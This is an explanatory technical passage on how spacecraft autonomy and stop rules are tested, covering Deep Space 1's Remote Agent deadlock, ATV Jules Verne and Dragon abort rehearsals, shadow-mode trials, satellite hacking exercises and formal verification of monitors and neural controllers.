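The designers had given the flight software a separate task that could cut off Remote Agent's communications and then shut it down, on a single command from the ground or from fault protection, so the team did not need the frozen software to stop itself. They had tested this by deliberately making Remote Agent use too much memory, processing time and radio capacity. The team let the program run while they collected data about the fault, and sent the command to halt the experiment at 4:10 p.m., according to Energy Daily's *HAL Gets A Bug In Deep Space*.

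That was nine hours after they noticed the problem. The delay was acceptable because the ion engine pushes very gently and the spacecraft was safe, but it would have been far too long during an approach to another object. The fault stopped a needed command from being sent, so a monitor checking for bad commands would have had nothing to catch. A stop rule therefore also needs a deadline for expected events. Here, a timer outside Remote Agent could have switched off the engine at the planned time.

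The team wrote a correction overnight, but the project declined to send it because it hadn't been tested enough. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* reports that engineers considered it safe to continue without changing the software. Three days later, Remote Agent ran a new six-hour plan with the bug still present and a procedure ready in case the software froze again. During that run, other software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state. Nobody had staged this failure, and Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine's start-up.

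### Showing that a craft can leave before it arrives

Space station managers require visiting craft to show that they can stop and retreat before they are allowed to come close. Europe's first cargo ship for the station, the Automated Transfer Vehicle Jules Verne, did this in stages in 2008.

| Date | Distance | What the craft did | Who or what triggered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Far from the station | Shut down its normal systems and made its emergency escape burn | A separate onboard safety unit |
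| 29 March | 3.5 kilometres | Escaped | Controllers in Toulouse |
| 31 March | 11 metres | Retreated to 19 metres | The station's crew |
| 31 March | 19 metres | Escaped | The station's crew |

The first demonstration was the riskiest for the cargo ship. Its emergency mode used separate computers, software, batteries, sensors and thrusters, and shared only the propellant with the main system (ESA, *Jules Verne demonstrates flawless Collision Avoidance Manoeuvre*, 2008). DART lacked this independence. The burn lasted 200 seconds, and the cargo ship would have been very hard to recover if something had gone wrong. The managers ran the test far from the station so that only the cargo ship was at risk.

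ESA's *Jules Verne demonstrates key capabilities* (2008) describes the 3.5-kilometre test, which covered both the approach by satellite navigation and the escape. ESA's *Impressive dress-rehearsal for Jules Verne ATV* (2008) covers the first approach with optical sensors two days later, along with tests of commands to hold, retreat and resume. The station's partners reviewed the results before they cleared the craft to dock on 3 April, according to *Jules Verne ATV given 'go' for docking* (2008).

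Dragon had a similar list in 2012. Within ten hours of launch, while still far from the station, the capsule was to perform one abort with a continuous burn and another with short pulses. *SpaceX COTS Demo C2+ Mission Summary* (Lindenmoyer, 2012) lists the hold and the retreat near the station as formal objectives, each tied to a flight rule and checked through telemetry. Dragon arrived 350 metres below the station, and the crew ordered the hold and the retreats.

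The capsule then had to make a real retreat. At 30 metres, its lidar, which measures distance with a laser, was picking up a stray reflection from part of the station, and NASA had the capsule back off to 70 metres. Discover's *Dragon is approaching the space station* reports that engineers narrowed the lidar's field of view to exclude the reflection, and the station's robotic arm caught the capsule later that day. The rehearsals had shown that backing away worked, so it was easy to decide to stop and fix the sensor.

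One success for each command is weak evidence, because by the formula above it is compatible with almost any failure rate. But the demonstrations were good at exposing faults that appear every time, such as reversed thruster settings like Hitomi's. They also tested the whole chain, from the astronaut's command to the thrusters, where the craft would use it. They did not test whether the craft's software would detect a real fault on its own, which is the harder part of the problem.

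### Running the software without letting it act

In a shadow-mode trial, like the one AstroForge plans, the new software logs its decisions while the existing controller or the operators stay in charge. Engineers then compare what the software would have done with what happened.

Engineers can count needless halts in shadow mode and lose only the time it takes to review them. Thirty similar satellites would collect the three years of operation mentioned above in 37 days. The satellites must meet varied conditions, because engineers would learn little about a solar storm from a month that was quiet for all thirty.

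It is much weaker evidence about missed halts, which engineers can observe only if a real hazard turns up. It also has the same weakness as replaying recorded data. Suppose the software would have started braking 12 metres from a forbidden zone, but the operators let the craft continue to 9 metres. From then on, the software is responding to a situation it would have avoided. Engineers can trust the log up to the first disagreement, but should use a closed-loop simulation to work out what would have happened next.

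Deep Space 1's team had planned a step between shadow mode and full control, in which Remote Agent would spend 12 hours carrying out a plan made on the ground, with no thrusting. On 6 May, a separate fault put the spacecraft into safe mode. Recovery took a week, and managers skipped the 12-hour run to save time for the more ambitious test.

### Attacking a satellite on purpose

Some operators test their satellites by inviting people to hack them. In 2023, the European Space Agency let a team from the aerospace company Thales hack its OPS-SAT satellite, and the US Air Force and Space Force held a hacking contest on Moonlighter, a small satellite launched for that purpose.

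When used to test a stop rule, such an exercise should measure whether attackers can make the spacecraft do something it should refuse, and whether they can make it halt at will. The attackers might replay old commands, feed false battery readings to the fault protection, or send invalid commands to see whether they trigger safe mode. Defenders should also have to end the halt and prove that the spacecraft is not compromised.

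A replica on the ground is better for most of this testing. Attackers can drain its battery or corrupt its memory, and engineers can then reset it and repeat the attack on a corrected version. In orbit, the organisers have to rule out any attack that could lose the satellite, including many that matter most to a stop rule. Flight tests use the real radio link and the real delay between passes, which a replica can only imitate.

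The statistics of clean runs do not apply to attack tests, because attackers choose their attempts rather than drawing them at random. A team's failure after a week shows only that this team could not break in within that time. One success is much more informative because it proves that a way in exists.

### What a proof can cover

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every possible behaviour of a system, instead of a sample. In model checking, a common method, a computer works through every state the system can reach.

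A simple monitor can have few enough cases to check them all. For example, a rule might halt after three bad readings in a row and stay halted until the ground releases it. It has four states: running after zero, one or two consecutive bad readings, or halted. At each check the reading is good or bad and a release command is present or absent, which makes 16 cases. A person could check them all and confirm that only a release ends the halt. Listing the cases also shows that the rule doesn't specify whether a release should work while the reading is still bad.

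Fourteen such monitors running together have about 268 million combined states, which a computer can still handle. Havelund and colleagues used a model checker called SPIN on part of Remote Agent in 1997, two years before the flight. SPIN searched up to 200,000 states in 20 seconds or less and found five errors, one with the same pattern as the deadlock that later occurred in flight. After the check, programmers wrote the code that deadlocked in flight, in a part of the program that nobody then verified.

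After the flight, Havelund and colleagues spent a weekend trying to find the deadlock without knowing where it was. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group built a small model of those lines, and the model checker found the error. The 1997 result helped because people in both groups recognised the pattern. This is strong evidence that model checking can find errors that long testing misses, though it relied on people who could pick out the suspicious code.

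In 1997, turning 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model took about 12 person-weeks. The model left out details, and nobody proved that the omissions were harmless, so a finding of no errors would have held for the model but only probably for the program.

Neural networks are harder to verify. In a common design, each unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so a network with 64 such units has up to 2⁶⁴ on-off patterns, or about 18 billion billion. The framework paper describes typical control networks as having two to six layers of 32 to 512 units each. For the largest of these, with 3,072 units, the number of possible patterns has 925 digits. Verification tools rule out most patterns in groups, but errors in their estimates accumulate when the tools follow the spacecraft over many steps.

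Hobbs and colleagues report that Stanford researchers worked with the STARS team on a small network that docks a simulated craft moving in two dimensions. They proved that, from anywhere in a bounded region, the craft would always dock eventually and would never do so above a safe speed. The STARS team says the result also shows that current methods work only for simple motion and networks with few inputs and outputs. *A Practical Framework* (2026) similarly calls formal methods impractical for complex spacecraft control.

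Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. *CLOCKWORK* (Boddy, Harp and Nelson, 2004) describes a computer system on the Boeing 777 airliner whose processors are shared among different tasks. An AI search program worked out the schedule, and a separate, more conventional tool verified it, so nobody had to prove anything about the search. Runtime assurance applies the same idea in flight.

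Checking outputs would not have caught Remote Agent's deadlock, because there was no output to check. A proof does not show whether the limits are right or the sensors are accurate. For example, software proved to meet Mars Polar Lander's written requirement could still have shut down the engines too early.
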